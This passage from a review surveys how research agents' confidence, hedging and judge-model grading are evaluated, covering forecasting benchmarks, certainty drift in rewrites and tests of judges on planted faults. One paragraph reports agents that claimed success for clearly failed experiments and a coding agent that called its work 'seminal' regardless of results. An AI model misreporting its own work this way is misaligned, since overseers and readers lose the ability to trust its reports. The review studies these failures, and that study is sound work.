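Forecasts provide a cleaner test because they can eventually be checked against what happened instead of a disputed label. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) gave ten models 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Each model made forecasts at five points between each market's opening and closing, with and without web search, making 15,000 forecasts in all. The models did not receive the market price, and the search returned only pages from before the forecast date.

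The study compares each model's Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment:

Brier skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive result means the model beat the market. Over all five points, search improved every model's skill, by 0.14 to 0.59. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still did slightly worse than the market, at −0.07. Four models with search beat the market just after it opened, when few people had traded, but all ten were far behind it just before it closed.

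Search made the forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and time. It helped all ten models on economic data and sport but harmed seven of them on politics. On political questions, GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 without search, almost matching the market, and −0.48 with it.

The study gives no margins of error, and its results for each subject come from only 30 markets. Because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, the results cannot show whether search made the models overconfident on politics or led them to favor the wrong outcome. But the overall gain matters for research agents because the extra information from searching can more than make up for any inflated confidence.

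In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several forecasting systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates smaller questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

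Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and a system can do well on those by repeating the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection, reporting that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but other evidence supports the concern. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 market forecasts, calculates that repeating the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

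Results on another forecasting platform, Metaculus, are less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters there remain ahead of the bots.

A good forecasting score is only partial evidence that an agent's stated confidence in its research is justified. There is no prediction market on whether tarovine prevents migraine, for example, so an agent asked about it would have to judge the evidence itself.

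### Guessing or declining to answer

An agent can also express doubt by declining to answer. Ordinary accuracy scores discourage this, because a guess might be right and a refusal never is. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) designed a test called AA-Omniscience that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It also reports how often a model guesses when it does not know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

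Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" can differ greatly even between models from the same company. In September 2026, the firm reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, so both have an accuracy of 60%. On the other 40, the first model answers wrongly 92% of the time and otherwise gives no answer. That produces about 37 wrong answers, so about 62% of the answers it gives are right. If the second model answers wrongly only 51% of the time, it gives about 20 wrong answers, and about 75% of its answers are right.

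A low guessing rate does not guarantee good calibration, because the test does not require models to state probabilities, and a model could get a rate of zero by refusing every question. The test also measures models answering short questions from memory, not research agents. An agent that can search might find an answer the model lacks, or it might find a misleading page and answer when the model alone would have declined.

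### From one answer to a whole report

Apart from the programming tasks, all these tests score a single short answer to a question. A report contains many claims, and evaluators have to label them with imperfect checkers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states a 90% probability for each of a large set of claims. If the checker mislabels one in five of the true claims and one in five of the false ones, it will mark 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of all the claims as true. The agent would appear overconfident by 16 percentage points entirely because of the checker's errors. Some of the checkers described earlier make errors at about this rate.

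A report also has to make clear what each probability covers. The sentence about tarovine contains four claims. If each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the whole sentence has only an 81% chance. A "95%" at the end of the sentence would therefore be too high if readers took it to cover all four claims together.

Perfectly calibrated probabilities for individual claims are not enough to calculate the chance that a conclusion resting on several of them is true, because that chance also depends on how the claims are related. In the earlier example of 140 claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all were true was 24% if they were independent and 87% if they came in groups of ten that were either all true or all false. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* lists confidence across interdependent claims as a direction for future work.

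The agent also chooses which claims to make, whereas in an ordinary test the evaluator chooses the questions. If the agent in the worked example added 100 obviously true statements at 100%, such as "migraine is a headache disorder", its ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0.075 and its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125, but its original claims would be no more trustworthy. A fair test would have to score the claims that matter to the report's conclusion separately from the rest.

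In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues described an agent that attaches confidence scores to individual statements in its reports. Scores above 6 count as high confidence and scores below 4 as low. The researchers measured the calibration of the agent's search model on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of search questions, but did not check whether the scored statements in its reports were true.

Even on the questions, the search model did only modestly well, with a normalised ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. An error of 0.34 is more than twice that in the worked example, though the paper calls it "notably low". The score is not meant as a probability of being right, so there is little reason to expect it to match a success rate.

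In one log from the paper, the agent's confidence rose without new evidence. While researching the investor Duan Yongping, the agent found a search extract listing three of his principles and gave a confidence of 3. It then opened the source, which returned only the same sentence, and raised its confidence to 8. One log cannot establish a pattern, but this one fits Xuan and colleagues' explanation that the act of looking adds to the agent's confidence.

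The confidence scores in the finished report are also hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues say the agent is more confident about objective evidence such as numbers, but it gave a 3 to a statement that Coca-Cola made up 11.07% of the portfolio of Warren Buffett's company and an 8 to a general statement about the simplicity and integrity of Duan's approach. The paper's discussion presents Buffett's investment in Coca-Cola as an example of high confidence, although a 3 is low by the paper's own thresholds.

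To test such scores, evaluators could collect statements from many reports, have people label each one true or false without seeing its score, and compare the share of true statements at each score. With 100 independent statements at a score where 80% are true, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. Statements from the same report often share sources, so a real test would need more. According to the paper's abstract, the method significantly increases users' trust, but the paper's experiments did not include users. More trust would help users only if statements scored 8 are true more often than statements scored 3.

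## Whether the wording matches the strength of the evidence

Most reports express confidence in words, not probabilities. "Tarovine prevents migraine" and "early evidence suggests that tarovine may prevent migraine" make the same claim with very different degrees of commitment. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language models hedged little and chose their hedges inconsistently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the meaning of hedges such as "I think" or "probably" depends heavily on context.

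### Two meanings of calibrated wording

Hedges can match the truth, so that claims marked "probably" are true more often than claims marked "possibly", and about as often as readers would expect. Hedges can also match the model's confidence, whether or not the model is right. For example, if a model has high confidence in the false claim that regulators have approved tarovine and writes "certainly", its wording matches its confidence but not the truth.

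To measure whether hedges match the truth, an evaluator removes the hedge from each claim, checks the bare claim, and counts how many claims with each hedging phrase were true. The hedge must be removed because a claim like "tarovine may prevent migraine" is almost impossible to prove false. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports such figures for "as far as I know" claims in two open models' answers.

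| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: correct | Llama: claims | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

When either model hedged a claim, more confident wording went with a higher chance of being correct, but fewer than half of the claims that Qwen called "likely" or introduced with "I believe" were correct. Qwen gave no indication of confidence in two-thirds of its claims. Only 59% of those were correct, although many readers would take a plain statement as settled.

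Words have to be converted into numbers before a calibration error can be calculated for them, as it is for stated probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several language models read a sentence and score the confidence it expresses from 0 to 100, based only on the wording and not on whether the claim is plausible. The models are also given data on how much confidence people think particular phrases express.

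Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoided this translation by measuring the effect on readers. Someone reads a passage and then forecasts the answers to related questions, and the passage is well calibrated if the forecasts are. Human forecasts are expensive, so they trained their model with simulated readers. The model's text still improved the calibration of human readers' forecasts, and it was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, text from models trained for factual accuracy. This approach suits long reports because it captures the combined effect of many hedges, but it covers only the questions the evaluator thinks to ask.

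Measuring whether hedges match a model's own confidence requires an estimate of that confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had a model answer the same question repeatedly and used a judge to find contradictions:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (answers that contradict it / all the extra answers)

Liu and Cohan measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of extra answers that don't contradict it, so if three of 20 contradict it, the confidence is 85%. They then averaged the confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge, for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

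The average confidence associated with a hedge predicted the model's confidence reasonably well when it used that hedge on new questions from the same set, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. On questions from a different set, the errors were 12 to 29 points. A model's "probably" may therefore indicate different levels of confidence about medicine and history.

The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the choice between "probably" and "possibly" conveyed little. Most models appeared to rank their hedges consistently from one set to another, largely because they distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models used each hedge more consistently but did not distinguish more clearly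 between hedges.

Agreement between answers is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can repeat the same guess every time. The models also gave short answers and were told to use at most one hedge per sentence, so the study tests the hedging vocabulary a research agent gets from its underlying model, not how the agent uses it in a report.

### Four ways to hedge badly

Suppose three small trials have tested the migraine drug tarovine. Two found fewer migraine days and one found no effect. All three found that the drug causes nausea, as did a study of 20,000 patients. A well-worded report might read, "Tarovine may reduce migraine days, though one of three small trials found no effect. It causes nausea."

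| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Certainty where the evidence is thin | "Tarovine reduces migraine days. It causes nausea." |
| The same hedge on every claim | "Tarovine may reduce migraine days. It may cause nausea." |
| A general disclaimer in place of specific doubts | "Tarovine reduces migraine days. It causes nausea. This report may contain errors." |
| Caution about what is well established | "Tarovine may reduce migraine days, though one of three small trials found no effect. Whether it causes nausea remains an open question." |

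Counting hedges would not catch these faults. The report that puts "may" on both claims has more hedges than the well-worded one, but it does not show a clinic manager which claim is in doubt. Too much caution can also do harm if it leads the manager not to warn patients about nausea.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to separate real caution from empty caution. Bakhshi's "genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of likelihood, as "may" and "some studies suggest" do. "Performed hesitancy" sounds uncertain without identifying any doubt, for example by remarking that a subject is complex. The study compares 75 essays by experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by language models. It also counts rhetorical devices, such as lists of three parallel phrases, and combines the counts per sentence:

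divergence = devices × performed markers / (genuine markers + 1)

The average score was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for the other writers and 0.017 for models. The models performed hesitancy roughly twice as often as either human group, and 24% of their essays left the question open at the end, compared with 2.7% of the experts'.

The formula is a poor measure of overclaiming. It multiplies by the number of performed markers, so a text with no such markers scores zero, however grand its claims. "Without question, tarovine transforms, restores and liberates lives" would get a perfect score. Genuine hedges also barely change the result, because the formula adds 1 to the number of hedges per sentence, and each group averaged only 0.18 to 0.28.

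Bakhshi's second measure, which divides genuine markers by the sum of performed markers and 1, has the same flaw. According to the paper, a result below 1 means that performed markers dominate, but experts averaged 0.27 even though they used about five genuine markers for every performed one.

The separate counts are more useful than either formula, but they rely on a language model's labels, which Bakhshi did not fully check against human labels. The essay instructions also called for honest engagement with uncertainty, which may have encouraged the models to end on an open question. The framework covers only wording, so it does not show whether a question is actually open.

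### How a hedge disappears

A report can become overconfident through a series of small changes, none of which looks like an invention:

- Source: "Tarovine may have reduced migraine days in this small sample."
- Notes: "Tarovine may reduce migraine days."
- Draft: "Tarovine reduces migraine days."
- Summary: "Tarovine is an effective treatment for migraine."

A paper may state its finding more strongly in one section than in another. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, while in the humanities and social science journals it was about equally strong throughout. An agent that cannot get past a paywall may see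 only the abstract and miss any more cautious wording in the discussion.

Thelwall did not test whether this makes an agent overconfident. The rating model had the full article and wrote no summaries. All the ratings came from one model and all the journals from one publisher, so the size of the effect with other models or publishers is unknown.

When an agent takes notes, it rewrites what it has read. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested rewriting in isolation. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as news and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. One radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a scan, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

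A judge model compared each rewrite with its original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one sounded more certain.

| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing science | 38–64% |
| Rewriting science as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrasing radiology | 24–38% |
| Simplifying radiology | 13–27% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. They were most likely to strengthen tentative sentences, and four of the five models strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain scientific findings. Human journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in only 24% of cases, though they worked under different conditions.

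The bias towards certainty varies by model and task. When the larger GPT-5.4 rewrote science as news, it raised the certainty in 15% of cases and lowered it in 31%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased radiology reports, however, nearly all of its changes in certainty were increases.

People disagree considerably about these judgements. Agreement among 129 annotators was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the annotators' average view better than a typical annotator did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a single annotator. However, many of the changes it counted may be too slight for most readers to notice.

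An agent may rewrite a finding several times before putting it in the report. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. For radiology, the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. It would have reached 67% if each round had independently strengthened a fifth of the remaining sentences, so some sentences probably keep their hedges however often a model rewrites them.

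In the test closest to an agent's work, models received 500 whole abstracts and had tasks that included summarising them as if for a literature review. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The method for matching claims in these longer texts has not been fully validated.

An agent drafting a paper may repeat overly optimistic claims from its own notes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have agents carry out research. The agents reported success when experiments had clearly failed, which the researchers traced to the agents' reliance on summary files written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. When writing papers, Claude Code called the work the first of its kind or claimed "seminal contributions" regardless of the results. Unlike the rewriting tests, these observations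 come from research agents, but four attempts are too few to show how common the problem is.

### When a summary widens a finding

A summary can also overstate a finding by widening its scope. "Tarovine may help people with migraine" is hedged but still too broad if the trials included only women under 40.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied this before most of the work on certainty described above. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for three kinds of change:

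- A finding about particular patients becomes a statement about a whole group.
- The past tense becomes the present, so "tarovine reduced" becomes "tarovine reduces".
- A description becomes advice, such as "doctors should consider tarovine".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the models were given a simple request to summarize the abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3's contained one. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

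Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to overgeneralise when summarising medical abstracts, though it did much better than Llama. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, it broadened the conclusions of 22 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed only two, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be chance. Peters and Chin-Yee nevertheless report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend Claude for this work.

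Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries only with the original texts, not with the wider evidence, so some of the broader conclusions may have been justified. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" is also less serious than giving unsupported medical advice. The models are all old now, and the study tested only summarising, not agents that search for and combine many sources.

Instructions help only if they address the right problem. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve meaning and avoid unsupported content reduced changes in certainty, but increases remained more common than decreases. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance, but even with all three instructions, about 40% of the rewrites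 changed the certainty.

Findings also conflict on whether removing randomness from a model's word choice helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set models to choose the most likely wording every time, and they recommend that setting. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty, mostly towards greater confidence. The two studies measured different faults in different models, so neither result is a safe general rule for research agents.

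### Tests of whole reports

Few studies appear to have directly tested hedging in agents' full reports. Yuan and colleagues point out that evaluations usually grade reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, none of which measures whether the reports' confidence is justified.

The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested commercial agents, using a judge that gave each answer to a debate question a single score for confident tone. These scores correlated at 0.72 with human annotators' scores, so the judge could recognise an emphatic answer fairly well. But one score for a whole answer cannot show whether the hedges are on the right claims, because a report that puts "may" on everything could get the same score as one that hedges only its weak claims.

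Jung and colleagues came closer to testing this when they compared medical answers with Cochrane reviews and found answers that overstated the certainty of the evidence. A fuller test would check every claim this way and also record claims that were too cautious.

### Scoring a claim against its evidence

Scientific papers already contain both the claims and the evidence needed for such a test. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, developed a method for scoring how far a paper's claims exceed its own results, using 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences:

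1. Eight language models pick out the authors' own claims from the abstract and introduction, and the majority decides.
2. The models find the passages, tables and figures in the rest of the paper that support each claim.
3. Each model scores the claim from 0, for wording that fits the evidence, to 1, for clear overstatement. It does this once using only the paper, and again with each peer review.
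4. The average of these scores becomes the standard for testing smaller models that James and colleagues train to do the same job.

The peer reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, but brought the models' judgements closer together. Two researchers rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample from a collection of more than 10,000.

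For example, James and colleagues wrote versions of a claim about how training changes a model's internal representation of sentences. A version that presented the change as one of several influences scored 0.1, and one that claimed a formal proof scored 0.85. They say only the wording changed, but the paper contained experiments and no proof, so the strongest version was false. The example therefore doesn't show how well the method detects an exaggerated tone when the facts stay the same.

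Humans also overstate findings, and humans wrote the papers in this collection. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that media reports overstate about 30% of scientific findings. Scoring agents' papers and human papers on the same scale would show whether agents overstate more.

The method doesn't check whether the evidence in a paper is real, so a modest claim about invented data could score close to 0. Applying it to an agent's paper would also require a separate check of the results.

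Narrowing an overstated claim is often a better correction than hedging it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) considers the claim that the AI Scientist autonomously performs scientific discovery. The paper narrows this to what the evidence supports, which is that the system automates much of the work of producing machine-learning papers and can reach workshop standard under restricted conditions. Adding "may" to the original claim would have left it just as broad. The narrower claim can be stated without a hedge because the evidence for it is good.

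### How readers respond to hedges

Hedging an AI's wrong statements can help people reject them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept statements from an AI partner. When the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged only the wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct statements hardly changed.

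An agent does not have the answers in advance, so it has to place hedges using its own estimate of uncertainty. When the AI did this, 69% of its hedges fell on wrong statements. Acceptance of those statements fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct statements it had hedged by mistake fell further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong statements without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence. None of these differences was statistically significant, so their sizes are uncertain.

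Readers may also disagree about what a hedge means. Suppose an agent's "likely" claims are true 70% of the time. One clinic manager might take the word to mean 60% and another 90%, so the same report would make one too cautious and the other too confident. An agent could avoid this by defining "likely" as about 70%. But the definition would help only if the agent used the word consistently from one subject to the next, which the models in Liu and Cohan's study did not do.

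## Whether the graders and tests can be trusted

Most published error rates for research agents depend on a judge model. If a judge misses half of the unsupported claims and raises no false alarms, the published rate will be half the true one. Judges have done poorly when researchers planted faults for them to find, but much better when researchers compared their grades with those of experts.

### Planted faults

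*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) tests judges on faults whose location and type the researchers know. They took logs and finished reports from strong research agents and had a language model rewrite only one step or passage in each. The 17 kinds of fault included invented evidence, a citation to the wrong source, a search that dropped one of the user's conditions, and a report that skipped part of the question. Two annotators confirmed that each altered version contained the intended fault and that the original did not.

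Each of the 14 judges scored the two versions in each of the 472 pairs separately, and was right only if it gave the original a higher score. No judge reached 55% accuracy in any of the three groups.

| Location of the fault | Pairs | Best judge | Best result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 37.1% | 19.3% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
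| Finished report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% | 38.0% | 35.0% |

Tied scores count as misses, so 50% is not the chance level. A judge that gave every version 4 out of 5 would score zero, and Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models, did score zero on reasoning. The low results don't mean that the judges preferred the faulty versions, and may come largely from grades too coarse to reflect one altered passage in a long document.

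In the tool-use group, most of the stronger judges had particular trouble verifying evidence. GPT-5.4 was right on 91% of the pairs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool, although there were only 11. It was right on 37% of those in which the agent had cited a source that did not support its claim or stated a fact found in none of its sources. The pattern was less clear in finished reports, where GPT-5.3-Codex did better on invented or unsupported content (52%) than on missing or irrelevant content (40%).

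Judges did much better when they graded one step or passage at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on finished reports rose from 33% to 57%, and GPT-5.4's from 38% to 55%. Scoring qualities such as factual accuracy separately, instead of giving a single overall score, also helped with reports. But a judge that reads only short passages can miss a fault that depends on the whole report, such as a gradual drift from the question.

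The test has no fault-free pairs, so it cannot measure how often a judge would raise a false alarm. All the judges tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. People also miss planted faults. In Huang and colleagues' DeepFact study, experts working alone labelled only 61% of the hidden claims correctly.

### Agreement with experts

Two other studies from 2026 report considerably more favorable results for judges. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare reports by an automated research system. To test the judge, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had five of them compare each of ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

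In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities, including importance and novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. Soundness, meaning whether the argument for an idea holds up, was the only quality on which Astra matched the experts less well than they matched each other. The scores of a smaller judge, Qwen3.8-27B, correlated with the experts' at 0.43 on average.

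Neither result shows that the judge was better than an expert. With only ten pairs of reports, the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' own 58%. A judge can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other just by being consistent. Suppose that experts lean towards one report in each pair, and that each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts then agree with probability

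0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A judge that always picked the report most experts preferred would agree with individual experts 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with them 68% of the time and sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs, so it may have been tracking the majority view well. But the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and coin flips would agree 50% of the time, so matching the experts is not a demanding standard.

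Results from other benchmarks are less favourable. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from earlier work and adds new ones for ScholarQA-CS2, a set of computer science questions.

| Benchmark | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
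| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepResearchGym (kappa) | 0.87 | 0.72 |

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The rows are not comparable with one another because the studies collected and compared preferences differently. Agreement can be compared within a row, and on four of the five benchmarks the judge agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

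In their own test, Hwang and colleagues had five experts rank reports by different systems in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. The benchmark's scores correlated with the experts' rankings at only 0.25 for individual reports, but at 0.40 or more for the average scores of whole systems. Averaging over many reports cancels some of the judge's mistakes. The researchers conclude that preference tests are suitable for ranking systems, but that to test a particular measure, such as citation support, experts must grade reports on that measure directly.

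### Why a judge can rank well and miss faults

Deciding which of two reports is better is much easier than finding what is wrong with either. Suppose one report on tarovine has two unsupported claims out of 40 and another has 16 out of 40. A judge that notices half the unsupported claims in each will find one in the first report and eight in the second. It will rank the reports correctly, but put their error rates at 2.5% and 20% instead of 5% and 40%.

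If the better-researched report is also better written, a judge might rank the reports correctly without checking a source, and so might an expert who gives only an overall preference. Agreement between them is therefore no evidence that either one checked the citations. In *Time to REFLECT*, the two versions of a report are nearly identical and equally well written, so a judge has to notice the altered passage to tell them apart.

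Liu and colleagues found that presentation affects some scores more than others. They had agents expand short descriptions of research ideas into detailed plans without changing the core idea. For one of their two systems, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the importance score fell slightly. Some of the increase may be justified, because a fuller plan explains steps that the short version left out. But a judge that rewards detail could also rate a long report as sounder than its evidence justifies.

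Changing the judge also affects rankings less than rates. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents could come up with the main contributions of published papers from earlier literature alone. The best system was credited with finding the key mechanism of 21% of the papers when GPT-6 Astra was the judge and 11% when Claude Opus 5.5 was, but it ranked first with both. The second judge on the *Into the Unknown* papers passed twice as many of the papers it regraded as the first judge had, but ranked the developers in the same order.

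### Which people, and what they are asked

A judge's agreement with humans can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, November 2026) used 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores of one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' average ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

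Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended mainly on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it, while the experts' ratings did differ between systems. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. A larger judge would be unlikely to agree more with the crowdworkers, because replacing a model of half a billion parameters with one of 32 billion raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowdworkers close to zero.

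The cause of the gap is unclear because the two groupsרated under different conditions. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated them once and anonymously. The study covers only short news summaries and one family of judges, so the gap could be smaller for research reports. Even so, a statement that a judge "agrees with humans" means little unless it specifies who the humans were and how they did the rating.

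How people check a judge's scores also matters. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed five annotators a judge's scores and reasons, covering 254 criteria in ten graded reports. The annotators marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable, and approved 97.5% of them. This is a weaker test than having people grade the reports independently. Someone might accept either a 6 or an 8 as reasonable for the same report, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong score look right. An annotator who reads only the judge's account of a report may also miss a fault that the account leaves out.

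In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students and three judge models separately graded GPT-5.4's analyses of human rights cases. The judge models' scores for how thoroughly the analyses covered each legal step had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The judge models agreed with one another more than the students did, which Raina and colleagues take as a sign that the models share a way of grading that differs from human judgement.

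That conclusion is plausible, but the students' grades were a weak standard. Most were 4s and 5s, and agreement between students, corrected for chance, was only 0.09. If that figure reflects how reliable one student's grade was, even a perfect judge would correlate with the average of the three students' grades at only about 0.48. The students and all three judges did agree on which of three sets of instructions produced the best analyses, so here too the ranking was more robust than the scores.

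### Correcting for known errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a usable error rate if people have measured how often it makes them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the form given by *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), it is

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of faults caught − false-alarm rate)

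Suppose a judge flags 20% of the claims in a set of reports. On claims that people have already labelled, it catches 80% of the real faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound claims. The estimated true rate is then

(0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.143

or about 14%. To check this, take 1,000 claims, of which 143 are faulty. The judge flags 114 of those and 86 of the 857 sound claims, which makes 200 in all. More than two in five of its flags are false alarms.

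The flagged share is too high in this example because sound claims far outnumber faulty ones, so there are more false alarms than missed faults. With these error rates, the flagged share would be too high if fewer than a third of the claims were faulty and too low if more than a third were. Raw scores can therefore make good agents look worse than they are and bad agents look better, which narrows the gap between their scores.

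The corrected figure has a wide margin of error because the judge's error rates are estimates. If people had measured those rates on 100 faulty and 100 sound claims, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% interval of about 5% to 22% for the true rate. With 20 claims of each kind, the interval would be 0% to 28%. In the larger sample, nearly four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so it would be better to label more sound claims than faulty ones. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a few claims of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

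The correction can be small for a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments in different reviews of a scientific paper made the same point. The model correctly classified 87% of the matching pairs and 97% of the non-matching pairs. With those error rates, a raw figure of 20% would stay at 20% because the misses and false alarms would cancel out. A raw figure of 5% would fall to about 2%.

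The correction is nearly useless for a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge catches 30% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound claims, a flagged share of 22% implies a true fault rate of 20%, while 24% implies 40%.

A report with no flagged claims may still contain faulty ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that evaluated transaction agents and detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge caught a fifth of individual faults and flagged none of 100 claims, up to about 15% of the claims could still be faulty. Without human labels, nobody would know what share of faults the judge missed, so the absence of flags would put no upper limit on the share of faulty claims.

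The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new reports as on the labelled claims. It still works if the new reports contain more or fewer faults, but not if the faults are harder to spot. That is likely when a developer measures the judge's accuracy on crude errors and then uses the judge to grade a better agent that makes subtler ones. A comparison of two agents will also be unfair if the judge is more lenient with one agent's writing style, unless evaluators measure the judge's error rates separately for each agent.

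### Live web or frozen pages

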